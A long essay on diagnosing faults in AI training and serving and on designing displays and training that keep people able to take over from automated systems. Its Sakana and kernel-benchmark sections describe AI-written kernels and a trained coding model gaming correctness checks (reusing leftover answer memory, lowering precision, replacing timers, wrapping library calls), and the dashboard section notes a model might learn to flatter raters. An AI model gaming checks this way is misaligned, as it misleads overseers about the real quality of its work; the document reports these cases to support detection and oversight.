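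They used these correlations without establishing why the run diverged. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, which soon stopped making progress, and resetting the factor, which rescued some runs but not others. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that publishes open AI models, still says that "we don't fully understand training instabilities".

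A rule that works on one run can be wrong for another. In an earlier Marin run, recorded in *Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss began to rise only after the learning rate had become low enough. The weights in the model's output layer had grown very large and were interacting badly with the low rate. Following OPT's rule and lowering the rate further might have made this worse. The team tracked the size of the weights and stopped their growth by adding a small penalty to the loss. The loss rose in both runs, so the engineers had to look inside the model to choose the right remedy.

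### The SmolLM3 seed error

Returning to a checkpoint also works only if a good one exists. Hugging Face's run for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, did not have one. The company trained the model on 384 chips for nearly a month, and solved three other problems before it reached the problem that made it start over.

Within hours of the first launch, training slowed sharply. The engineers listed what had changed since their small trial runs: the full 24-terabyte dataset, many more planned steps and perhaps the condition of the hardware. The slowdowns coincided with disk-read delays, which occurred because shared storage was removing parts of the dataset to make room. The team copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine with a copy, but brief drops in speed continued.

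They could reproduce these drops on any single machine, so broken hardware was not the cause. When they cut the planned steps from 3.2 million to 32,000, the drops became smaller. This led them to the data loader, the software that feeds text to the model, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. When they switched to the loader from their previous model, the loss became noisier, which reminded them of an old bug in which the software shuffled documents but not the sequences within a batch. The replacement loader had a similar weakness, so they shuffled the sequences in advance.

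The Hugging Face team found the growing index by experiment. They recognized the shuffling problem because they had seen something similar before, so they could fix that problem quickly without reasoning from first principles.

The relaunched run looked healthy for two days. At about a trillion tokens, tests showed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mixture. SmolLM3's loss was falling smoothly and its scores were improving, but too slowly for a model of its size.

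The engineers had already tested each change to the model's design and data, so they turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits a model's large tables of weights between chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on one chip, while each copy of SmolLM3 needed two. Nobody had suspected the splitting because the small trials had also used it and given sensible results, but comparing those trials with one another could not reveal a fault they all shared.

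To test the idea, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's settings twice, once split between two chips and once whole. The split version had consistently higher loss and lower scores, which showed that the fault was related to the splitting but not what caused it. The team then compared the weights and examined the code, and found that both chips were using the same random seed, the number software uses to generate a sequence of random values.

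Training starts from random weights so that different parts of the model can learn different things. Parts that start out alike tend to receive similar updates and remain alike. Because both chips used the same seed, their starting weights were correlated, and the model began with less variety than its size implied. Within a day of noticing the poor scores, the team fixed the bug by adding each chip's number to the seed. The split and whole versions then matched, and the team trained two more 3-billion-parameter models to check that nothing else was wrong.

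An engineer who knew only the rule of thumb that weights should match across chips could mistake this fault for normal behavior. The rule holds when each chip has a full copy of the model, but when two chips hold different parts of one copy, matching weights are the error. To tell which case applies, the engineer has to understand what the software has divided between the chips and why the initial weights are random.

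None of the usual rules would have saved the run. Rolling back would have failed because every checkpoint came from the same faulty start, and skipping data or changing the learning rate would have left the weights correlated. Hugging Face restarted training from the beginning, discarding the work done on about 9% of the planned tokens, or roughly 18,000 chip-hours. Continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

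One team had all the knowledge this diagnosis needed. It had trained SmolLM2 and kept the model's intermediate checkpoints for comparison, knew which components it had tested, and could read and change the training code. If AI systems ran the trials instead, people taking over would need the same record of what each trial had changed and what all the trials had in common. This case was also easier because the fault appeared in a model small enough to train twice, while some instabilities appear only in large models.

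### Marin 32B's loss spikes

Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model with much the same recipe as its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, but saw many more loss spikes than in that run or in a trial at 70 billion parameters. When the team asked outsiders for advice, some called the run doomed, and others thought the spikes were acceptable as long as the loss recovered.

Large gradients often preceded a spike, so at about step 56,400 the engineers lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, close to the usual size. They later also capped the updates to the weights and skipped steps whose updates were unusually large. These measures may have softened the spikes but did not stop them, and by step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, they had become unavoidable.

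The team next tried to rescue the run without changing the model. They rebuilt the history that the optimiser (the software that updates the weights) uses to calculate each step. Training was stable for a few thousand steps, then became unstable again. They switched to another optimiser, but the loss eventually rose with that one too.

QK-Norm was the remedy that worked. It changes attention, the part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention calculates a score for each pair of tokens from two lists of numbers, the query and the key, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of about 73% and 27%. If the numbers in the lists grow until the scores are 20 and 10, the first share exceeds 99.99%, and attention becomes almost all-or-nothing. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys to prevent this growth.

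When Marin continued training from the step 80,000 weights with QK-Norm added, the spikes disappeared. The loss rose at first because the attention layers had to adapt, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the training already done.

The team knew from reports by other developers, including Google DeepMind and the group behind the open model OLMo, that QK-Norm helps prevent spikes in large models. They added it without first establishing why their own model was unstable. Marin concluded that the problem lay in attention, and the failure of the other remedies supports this. But the team pointed out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so different settings might have worked too. The restart also raised the learning rate gradually over its first 1,000 steps, which could have helped but is unlikely to be the whole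 explanation, because the run remained stable for the next 80,000 steps.

Engineers can therefore rescue a run without a settled explanation if they know a remedy that others have tested and can see from the curve whether it works. The engineers on this run still needed to understand the model well enough to replace one part and keep the rest. They had no way to predict when the next model would need the same treatment, and they had wrongly expected this one to be stable without QK-Norm because the 8- and 70-billion-parameter runs had been.

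For a later problem in the same project, the engineers did have to find the cause. After the first attempt at the final stage of training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The engineers noticed that it did much better when they formatted the questions differently. They found that its training data had accidentally included the test questions.

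Such a leak normally raises a score, but here the leaked solutions lacked the calculation tags that the standard version of the test includes, so the model had learned to assign those tags a very low probability. The team had already changed its software to remove the file with the test questions, but the cluster still held an older copy of the dataset. The people who had prepared the data knew its history and format, which they needed to find the cause. After the team replaced the mathematics data and resumed training from step 160,000, the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

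### Three overlapping faults in serving Claude

After training a model, a company serves it, which means running it to answer requests. A serving fault can make the model seem less capable even though its weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models at the same time in August and September of that year.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | First remedy |
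| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | 5 August | Some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for very long inputs | Corrected routing on 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Rollback on 4 September |

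The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic could not distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a consistently poor experience while others noticed nothing.

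The first heuristic that Allspaw identified at Etsy was to look for a recent change. Here, that would have led to the load balancer, where a change had made an older fault worse. Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect this change with the fault. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so no single explanation fit the reports.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. In December 2024, engineers had discovered that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable next token when running on Google's TPU chips, and they had added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two steps that used different numerical precision. For example, token probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format that the models used. A 32-bit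 calculation ranks the first higher, so steps that should pick the same token can disagree.

In August 2025, the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. They had been right about the precision error, but they did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

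The bug also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so investigating it could alter the symptom. Anthropic reproduced the failure in a short program and sent it to the compiler engineers who had developed the approximate method. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which was evidence that the fault arose in the translation for TPUs. Anthropic's engineers found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, so they switched to it without waiting for a corrected compiler.

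Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared. The diagnosis depended on users' examples of bad answers, Anthropic staff's knowledge of the deployments and the old workaround, and the compiler engineers' knowledge of the algorithm. Privacy controls made this evidence harder to bring together because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

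Anthropic rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 without a diagnosis. Its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug there, but the bug might have been present and the rollback was easy.

A similar episode followed in 2026, in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt coding quality. The third was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude continued to work with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

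Human and automated reviewers had approved the faulty code, and it had passed several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, and the company's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that an AI executive at AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic said users had made the diagnosis possible by posting specific, reproducible examples.

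### Sakana AI's kernels

In the Claude cases, people had designed the software they were diagnosing. In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Training and serving both depend on kernels, so faster ones save money. The system produced many versions, kept the fastest ones that passed a correctness test, and built on those. Sakana claimed the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's standard operations.

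Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels, and outsiders who analysed them could not confirm the speed-ups. The company then said its system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It had already thrown out some results that reused the output of an earlier calculation, so it knew of this type of exploit but still missed cases. Techmeme's summary of an interview with Nikkei Asia, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, put the preliminary corrected gain at 10% to 100%, or at most about twice as fast.

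Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how such an exploit works. The test runs a trusted version of the operation, then the new kernel, and compares their outputs. If the new kernel's output is assigned memory that the trusted version has just used, the correct answer may still be there, so a kernel that calculates nothing can pass in almost no time. One defence, used in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), is to keep the trusted answer's memory reserved until the comparison is complete, so that the new kernel cannot receive it.

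An engineer can also detect such a result without knowing how the kernel achieved it. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the relevant 16-bit format, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the standard kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, a perfect replacement could be only about 1.4 times as fast, so a claimed hundredfold improvement is impossible.

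Like a mass balance, this limit exposes faults nobody has imagined, but the engineer has to apply it to the right operation. Sakana reported a speed-up of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. A kernel that skips the zeros does far less arithmetic, so a large gain there may be real. Outsiders could check the kernels without understanding how the AI system had arrived at them, as long as they had access to the kernels and knew what each operation had to do and how fast a chip could do it.

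Later tests still found exploits. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit was calculating with less precision than the task required, and some submissions replaced the test's own timing functions. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tightened the tests, then used two AI models to audit 453 kernels that had passed and appeared faster than the standard ones. The audit confirmed six exploits. This rate is not comparable with the first because the audit covered only kernels that had passed stricter tests, and its count excludes anything both models missed. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the software that serves a model and measures the whole system's delay and accuracy, so work hidden from a kernel's own timer still slows the answers or makes them wrong.

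When such a test also supplies the reward in a training run, the model learns the exploit. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model developed largely by AI systems. At first, the model was rewarded for any response that gave the right numbers and contained a kernel written in the Triton language. It learned to wrap the standard library's calculation in a nominal kernel, or to submit a kernel that only copied values to the output.

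Reducing the reward for these answers would not have been enough. An attempt that failed to compile earned 0.05, so an exploit that earned 0.2 would still have been the better choice. The developers' AI-led process set the reward for a detected exploit to zero. At first it applied the same restriction to every task. This rejected valid kernels, because some tasks required the new kernel to do the whole calculation while others allowed the standard library to do part of it. The corrected reward had to follow each task's definition, which could not be determined from the numerical output alone.

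## Interfaces designed for faults nobody anticipated

Engineers diagnosed the faults in SmolLM3 and Claude using comparisons they had to devise after the trouble had started. A display could run such comparisons continuously and show the results to whoever takes over. Its designer would have to decide what to show without knowing what will break.

After Three Mile Island, control-room designers mostly chose a set of events and worked out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen objected that this method cannot, by definition, cope with events outside the set. Suppose the list for a heated tank contains a stuck inlet valve and a dead heater. An inlet flowmeter and a thermometer are enough to tell these faults apart, so the designer has no reason to add an outlet flowmeter. If the tank then leaks, the operator cannot compare inflow with outflow, however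 well they understand tanks. The designer could add leaks to the list, but the same problem would remain for any other unlisted fault.

Mitchell and Miller proposed the operator function model, a design method that starts from the operator's work instead. It breaks each control function into tasks and actions, and designers have used it for a manufacturing system and a satellite ground station. Vicente and Rasmussen saw the same gap in this method, because nobody can list the tasks that an unforeseen disturbance will require. Mitchell had acknowledged that the model was for normal work and predictable faults.

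An incomplete display can also make people perform worse. In an experiment by Hollnagel, control engineers tended to disregard how a process functioned and treated it as if it were laid out the way the screen showed it. In a study of management decisions, Smith gave one group a deliberately incomplete decision tree and another no diagram. The group with the diagram did worse because they took the diagram for the whole problem.

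### The three principles

Vicente and Rasmussen's alternative, ecological interface design, starts from the system's constraints. The name reflects a debt to the psychologist James J. Gibson, who argued that people steer by patterns they can see directly, such as the way a scene streams past a moving car. People cannot see an energy balance directly, so an ecological interface turns relations of this kind into visible patterns. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that older control rooms typically contained all the necessary data but did not arrange them to make these relations stand out.

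The abstraction hierarchy tells the designer what to include. Three principles, one for each level of performance, then guide how to present it:

1. **Skill-based performance:** the operator should be able to act directly on the display, and its parts should combine in the same way as the operator's movements. Dragging a valve setting with a mouse keeps hand and eye working together, whereas typing a command does not. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to skilled musicians, who read notes in groups and play them in groups.
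2. **Rule-based performance:** each constraint should correspond to one cue on the screen, and always to the same one.
3. **Knowledge-based reasoning:** the display should represent the system as an abstraction hierarchy, so that the operator has a system model to look at and does not have to hold the whole network of causes in memory.

The second principle is meant to prevent what happened at Three Mile Island, where the pressurizer level was a good cue only while the cooling loop was in its usual state. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted the operators to have a cue that showed directly when the water had reached saturation. They point to a display by Beltracchi that plots the plant's steam cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy. An operator who responds to such a cue is still following a rule, but the rule comes from the physics of the plant, so it remains valid in conditions that nobody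 has rehearsed. This gives the operator much of the benefit of knowledge-based reasoning with no more effort than rule-based performance requires.

This trade-off is attractive for takeover, but only if the operator has used the display long enough to read its patterns at a glance.

### A balance drawn as a line

Researchers have tested the principles mainly on DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, for which they built two displays. The physical display is a piping diagram of the type common in industry. It shows the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, and the temperatures and flows the operator has to achieve. The physical-plus-functional display adds the upper levels of the hierarchy, including the mass and energy balances.

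For each reservoir, the second display marks inflow and outflow on two parallel scales and joins the marks with a line. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold steady. If 10 kg/s enters and 8 kg/s leaves, the line slants and the level should rise. If the level rises more slowly than the slant indicates, as in the tank with the missing kilogram, the operator can see that something is wrong without calculating the difference between the flows. A similar line shows the energy balance.

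Psychologists call a figure's lean an emergent feature, a property of the whole that none of its parts has alone. A common industrial example is an octagon with one variable plotted on each of its eight spokes. The octagon is symmetrical in normal operation, so an operator notices that it is lopsided before reading any of the eight values.

### Experiments on DURESS

In *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) ran the first test with novices and with experts in the theory of heat and fluids. They watched DURESS for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final values of its variables and diagnosed its condition. In some trials the plant worked normally, in others it had a single fault, and in the rest its variables changed in ways that broke the laws of physics. To make sure they had to reason, Vicente gave them no training in diagnosis,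 no feedback and only one session to get used to each display.

People diagnosed faults better with the functional display, but mainly if they were experts. Those who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the functional variables well, while memory for component settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. Memory was significantly worse when the plant's behavior violated the laws of physics, even though the screen looked the same, so the experts were not simply benefiting from better graphics. Vicente concluded that the functional display helped because it matched the system model the experts already had. This is discouraging for operators whose own model has decayed or never formed. The experiment also tested only people who were watching the plant, not controlling it.

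Practice might give novices what the experts already had. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente followed people for six months as they started up, tuned and shut down a later version of DURESS and handled routine and non-routine faults. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people who used the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner, although individuals differed substantially.

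Other experiments with simulated faults, including one by Pawlak and Vicente, also favoured ecological displays. However, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente found two weaknesses in this evidence. First, the same fault can be harder for some people than for others, and someone who isn't using a broken valve may never encounter the fault. Second, a display that gives better results during faults might be better all the time. To show that it helps specifically with novelty, researchers have to show that performance drops less with that display than with others when something new happens.

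Hajdukiewicz and Vicente therefore changed the plant in the same way for everyone. Sixteen engineering students, eight with each display, practised bringing DURESS to a steady state for 60 trials. In the last 20 trials, the equipment responded at speeds ranging from a tenth of normal to ten times normal. Completion times rose by an average of 24% with the functional display and 43% with the physical one, a significant difference. The students had met two such trials early in the experiment, so the change was not completely new, and they did not have to diagnose anything. But the smaller slowdown with the functional display is better evidence than a simple comparison of scores that this display makes people less dependent on a fixed routine.

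Two of the eight students with the physical display also adapted well. They had worked out that the first heater's setting should match the demand on its reservoir, and the second heater's should be a third of the demand on its reservoir. This worked because the target temperatures never changed. If water enters at 10°C, each kilogram needs 30 degrees of warming for the first reservoir but only 10 for the second. These students had found part of the energy balance by reasoning, without seeing it on a screen.

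The second experiment tested whether people were relying on the shapes. Another 16 students learned to use the functional display, and in the last 20 trials the researchers varied its scales without changing the plant. They altered the scales of the mass and energy graphics for half the students, so that a vertical line no longer meant a balance, and the scales of the individual components for the other half.

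| Change in the last 20 trials | Balance graphics altered | Component scales altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to complete a trial | +33% | +14% |
| Time spent oscillating around the target | +228% | +110% |
| Number of oscillations | +190% | +51% |

The students had evidently been relying on the balance lines. This supports the theory but also shows a drawback, because after some 19 hours of practice most of them struggled when the lines changed meaning. Again, two of the eight students affected had little trouble, and both reported calculating the missing quantities themselves. An ecological interface can reduce the need for reasoning, but people who can still do that reasoning are better protected if the display fails.

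### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Students running a small simulated plant are poor stand-ins for professionals, so Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews from a working nuclear plant, using a full simulator of its 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* compares these displays with a computerised version of the plant's original panels and with a version that process experts had improved with trend graphs and some graphics of their own. The comparison covered only the turbine side of the plant.

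Plant procedures could resolve the disturbances in only three of the six scenarios. The researchers scored the periods before and after the first alarm separately in each scenario. An expert watched the crew and awarded points against a solution that other specialists had prepared.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four combinations, monitoring before the alarm when the event was outside the procedures. They made no difference in the other three, including after the alarm in the same scenarios. Lau and colleagues had expected the greatest advantage when procedures did not apply, so the result partly confirms the theory. Noticing trouble before the alarm gives people more time, which matters a great deal in a takeover. But the result does not support the stronger hope that seeing the constraints will also help a crew work out what to do. With only six crews, the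 study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### When the sensors are wrong

The accuracy of a balance line depends on its meters. Vicente and Rasmussen admitted that sensor readings are always noisy, so observed values never exactly match expected ones even in a healthy plant, and that existing sensors cannot measure some variables at all. Critics also worried that operators would mistake a vivid picture of the plant for the plant itself and trust it when its data were false. The opposite argument is that a display of several related quantities lets operators catch a bad reading, because it will be inconsistent with the others.

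Studies of failed sensors mostly support the second argument. *Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display of a simulated pasteurisation plant with a conventional piping diagram, each with a minimal and a fuller set of instruments. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set, which answers the objection only for organisations willing to pay for the extra sensors. In a simulated power plant, Burns found that people detected sensor faults fastest when related data were least integrated, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when the data were most integrated.

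Bijsterbosch and colleagues tested a situation closer to the oversight of AI, in which an automated system gives advice based on faulty data. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who knew the display but were not professional controllers. Each supervised simulated air traffic on a radar screen. When they selected an aircraft, the screen showed a diagram of every speed and heading they could instruct it to fly, with triangles covering the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft.

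Radar supplied the positions on the screen, but the triangles depended on positions that the aircraft broadcast. In half of the test scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. This shifted its triangle and could open a gap in the diagram where there was no safe route. In each of these scenarios, three of the four pieces of automated advice were wrong. The system carried out any advice that the participant did not reject within 30 seconds.

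All participants could in principle match a triangle to its aircraft by the triangle's direction and width. Half of them could also click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point to an aircraft to highlight its triangle. In complex traffic, significantly more people in this group identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error (p = 0.046). But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and both groups often accepted it.

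This seems to be mainly because participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the system had given advice about it. Many pressed "accept" just to get control and then did what they wanted, so the number of acceptances is a poor measure of trust. The diagnosis result is more relevant, but it comes from eight people per group and is the only clear success among many comparisons.

In the experiment, the diagram showed participants every safe option, which made them more likely to disagree with a system that recommended only one. Supervisors are there to disagree when the advice is wrong, but when it is right, they spend time and attention replacing one good solution with another. Any display for AI oversight would have to deal with this conflict. Participants who could highlight the links also opened more diagrams than the others in one of the conditions with a fault, and took longer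 to respond to the advice.

Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) wrote in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* that many attempts to apply the approach outside process control had led to usability concerns and misconceptions. One natural misunderstanding is that such a display should be easy to use at first sight. The Delft researchers chose people who already knew how their diagram worked, and warned that ecological displays are not intuitive by default and always require training. Borst and colleagues expected designers to eventually drop the word "ecological" and concentrate on helping people think productively.

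### From plants to software

Vicente and Rasmussen claimed that the approach should work with any constraint that the designer can describe, but considered this an open question until someone tested it. Designers have since applied it in areas including computer networks, anaesthesia and aircraft. Software has many constraints that designers can describe. In the website outage caused by backups, for example, each network link had a known capacity. A display of traffic against capacity would have shown the search engineers which link was overloaded. They learned this from a network engineer instead.

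Two of the faults in serving Claude also broke rules that a designer could have stated beforehand. One rule is that short requests should go to servers configured for short inputs, so in a grid of request types against server types, the cells for mismatched pairs should be empty. The routing error would have filled some of those cells while engineers could still learn little from user complaints. The other rule is that the most probable next token should always be among the candidates, and a display could show how often it was missing in a sample of answers. The bug that broke this rule changed with the operations around it, so engineers would have had to run the check separately to avoid hiding the fault.

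The right constraint to display is easy to choose once the fault is known. The SmolLM3 team could have displayed the correlation between the starting weights on each pair of chips that shared a copy of the model. Someone who asked why the weights start out random might have thought of this, but experienced engineers did not. Software also changes much faster than a power plant, so even a complete display would soon omit something unless its designers updated it with every change.

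Van Paassen and colleagues found that ecological displays for vehicles have generally supported control over one time span, such as avoiding terrain in the next few seconds or planning a flight hours ahead. They wrote in 2018 that designers had yet to integrate several spans in one interface. An interface for a training run needs to cover at least two, because a bad gradient appears in a single update, while SmolLM3's slow learning became obvious only after a trillion tokens.

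### What a training dashboard could show

The relations in a training run differ in how firmly they hold. The table is an illustration of what a designer could draw.

| Relation | Possible display | How firmly it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens loaded and tokens used in updates | Two marks joined by a line, vertical when they are equal | Exactly, by design |
| Weights in duplicate copies of the model | One bar per copy showing its difference from the others, flat when they agree | Exactly, by design |
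| Gradient size before and after the cap | A line that leans whenever the cap is acting | Exactly, but some leaning is normal |
| Loss and the forecast from smaller runs | A curve inside a band | Roughly, from experience |
| Test scores and those of an earlier model at the same point | Two curves, one expected to stay above the other | Roughly, from experience |
| Reward and the real quality of the work | None that would work for every task | Unknown |
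| Good behaviour in tests and good behaviour in use | None | Unknown |

The first three rows resemble the balances in DURESS. The gradient line would be especially useful in a takeover, because it shows changes that an automatic control has been masking. If the cap is 0.2 and the gradients have grown to 1.0, the line leans heavily because the cap is cutting each gradient to a fifth of its size.

For relations that hold only roughly, designers have to judge how wide to make the band of acceptable values. A narrow band will set off alarms when the data changes harmlessly, while a wide one would let a model that learns slightly too slowly go undetected for weeks.

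A designer has nothing reliable to draw for the last two rows. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote that their approach can succeed only as far as designers understand the system they are building. Engineers understand the machinery of training well enough to state many of its constraints, but nobody can yet write down the relations that a model's learned behaviour must satisfy. When an AI system designs the training pipeline, people may not know all the constraints on the machinery either. They could require the AI system to list the relations it designed the pipeline to satisfy, but they would need an independent way to find any it left out.

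A dashboard that shows only the known constraints could therefore mislead its users. Every line could be vertical while the model learns to flatter its raters, and Smith's experiment suggests that people may mistake a partial picture for a complete one. Designers could leave a visible blank for each relation that nobody knows how to measure, but the experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues with incomplete fault diagrams suggests that such reminders would help only partly.

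## Training that keeps people able to take over

An ecological interface helps only people who can reason about what it shows, and that ability needs practice. Novel failures are hard to practise for because, as Bainbridge pointed out, trainers cannot simulate unknown faults and may not know how a plant would behave in a fault they can predict but have never experienced. She concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can still make trainees work out what is happening by simulating rare events that the trainers understand and the trainees do not.

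Bainbridge also criticised training that consists mostly of procedures, because employers rely on operators to notice and fill the gaps in those procedures. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to supply intelligence. The problem is greatest in the most reliable systems, whose operators get the least practice from ordinary work.

### Five kinds of practice

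| Kind of practice | What people do | Level of performance it mainly exercises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular manual operation | Run the system by hand for part of their working time | Skill-based and rule-based |
| Simulator sessions on rare events | Rehearse emergencies that designers have foreseen | Rule-based |
| Diagnosis exercises | Find the cause of a fault they have not seen before | Rule-based at first, then knowledge-based |
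| Unpredictable scenarios | Deal with a failure without knowing its type or timing | Rule-based, and knowledge-based when no rule fits |
| Rotation through hands-on work | Spend weeks or months building, running or repairing the system | All three |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators evidently wanted this, since she knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. Manual operation keeps people familiar with the current state of the real system, which a simulator cannot do. But the system is usually working normally while they practise, so they learn little about faults.

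Bainbridge considered simulator practice essential where manual control is impractical. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for some fault-finding exercises, but not for faults that people can identify only by watching how readings change. Citing work by the psychologist Keith Duncan, she also warned that learning to recognise known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones.

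Rotation is the most expensive of the five. The case for it comes mainly from Bainbridge's argument that people develop knowledge of a system by using it and getting feedback. *Training Process Control Skills* (Shepherd, 1992), a paper on chemical plants, similarly advises against full-time instructors because they may lose up-to-date knowledge of the process. An engineer who only supervises AI agents could fall behind in the same way, and a few weeks of writing and debugging training code might restore some of that knowledge.

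### Strategies for finding an unfamiliar fault

A general strategy can give operators quite specific guidance on where to look for a fault. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986), which reports a Nordic project that Rasmussen contributed to, distinguishes two ways of searching. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the symptoms with those of known faults. In a topographic search, the operator compares how parts of the system are working with how they should be working, judges each part good or bad, and narrows the search to the bad region.

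Suppose a process has sixteen stages in sequence, and a fault in one of them is spoiling the final output. The operator checks the output of the eighth stage. If it is good, the fault is in the last eight stages, and if it is bad, the fault is in the first eight. Each further check halves the number of stages that could be faulty, so four checks are enough to find the right one.

A topographic search suits novel failures because it depends on knowing how the system normally works, not on having seen the fault before. It also puts little load on memory, but it can require many readings because it takes only a good-or-bad judgement from each one. An experienced operator who recognises a fault needs far fewer. The operator can also form a hypothesis and work out what symptoms it would produce, which again takes few readings but requires a lot of memory and reasoning.

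The search also needs a reliable standard for what counts as good. SmolLM3's small trials could not serve as one, because they all had the same seed error.

Shepherd describes a course that teaches topographic search as a set of five to ten rules of thumb. Trainees first learn how material flows through the plant and how its control loops work. The first rule is to locate the disturbance. If no loops return material to an earlier stage, the fault is probably close to the symptom furthest upstream. The second rule is to check whether the automatic controls in that area are working. A later rule is that if the controls are working but a tank's level is high and its outflow is low, something is blocking the outlet.

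Trainees practise each rule on suitable problems before they learn the next. The trainer hides the instrument readings and reveals each one only when the trainee asks for it. The order of the requests shows whether the trainee is following the strategy or guessing from an overall pattern. Without this check, a trainee could answer every exercise correctly and still have no method for diagnosing a new fault.

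These exercises can provide a lot of practice in a short time. *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (Duncan and Shepherd, 1975) describes an early trial in which trainees saw an average of 89 failure displays in 30 minutes. A full simulator that plays out each fault in real time could cover only a few in the same period.

Shepherd held that the rules transfer to faults trainees have never met, while pattern recognition does not, but his 1992 paper gives no test results to support this. In the Nordic project, operators who took a course in diagnostic rules were very satisfied with having a structured method for disturbances that few or no instructions covered, and instructors wanted diagnosis to be part of basic training. However, their satisfaction does not show that the course improved their diagnoses. The project also built its rules only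 from cases that crews had diagnosed correctly, so it could not show whether crews who failed had followed the same rules.

### Plant theory or diagnostic rules

One experiment compared teaching theory with teaching rules, using two simulated chemical plants. One group received a "technical story" about how the first plant worked, and the other received a set of diagnostic heuristics. Both groups then practised finding faults and took a test that included faults they had already seen, new faults of the same types, and new faults of different types.

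Both groups improved on the faults they had already seen. On new faults of familiar types, the group that had learned the technical story did better, which conflicts with Shepherd's emphasis on rules. Neither group could solve new faults of unfamiliar types. Both did well on the second plant, which had the same components and variables in a different layout.

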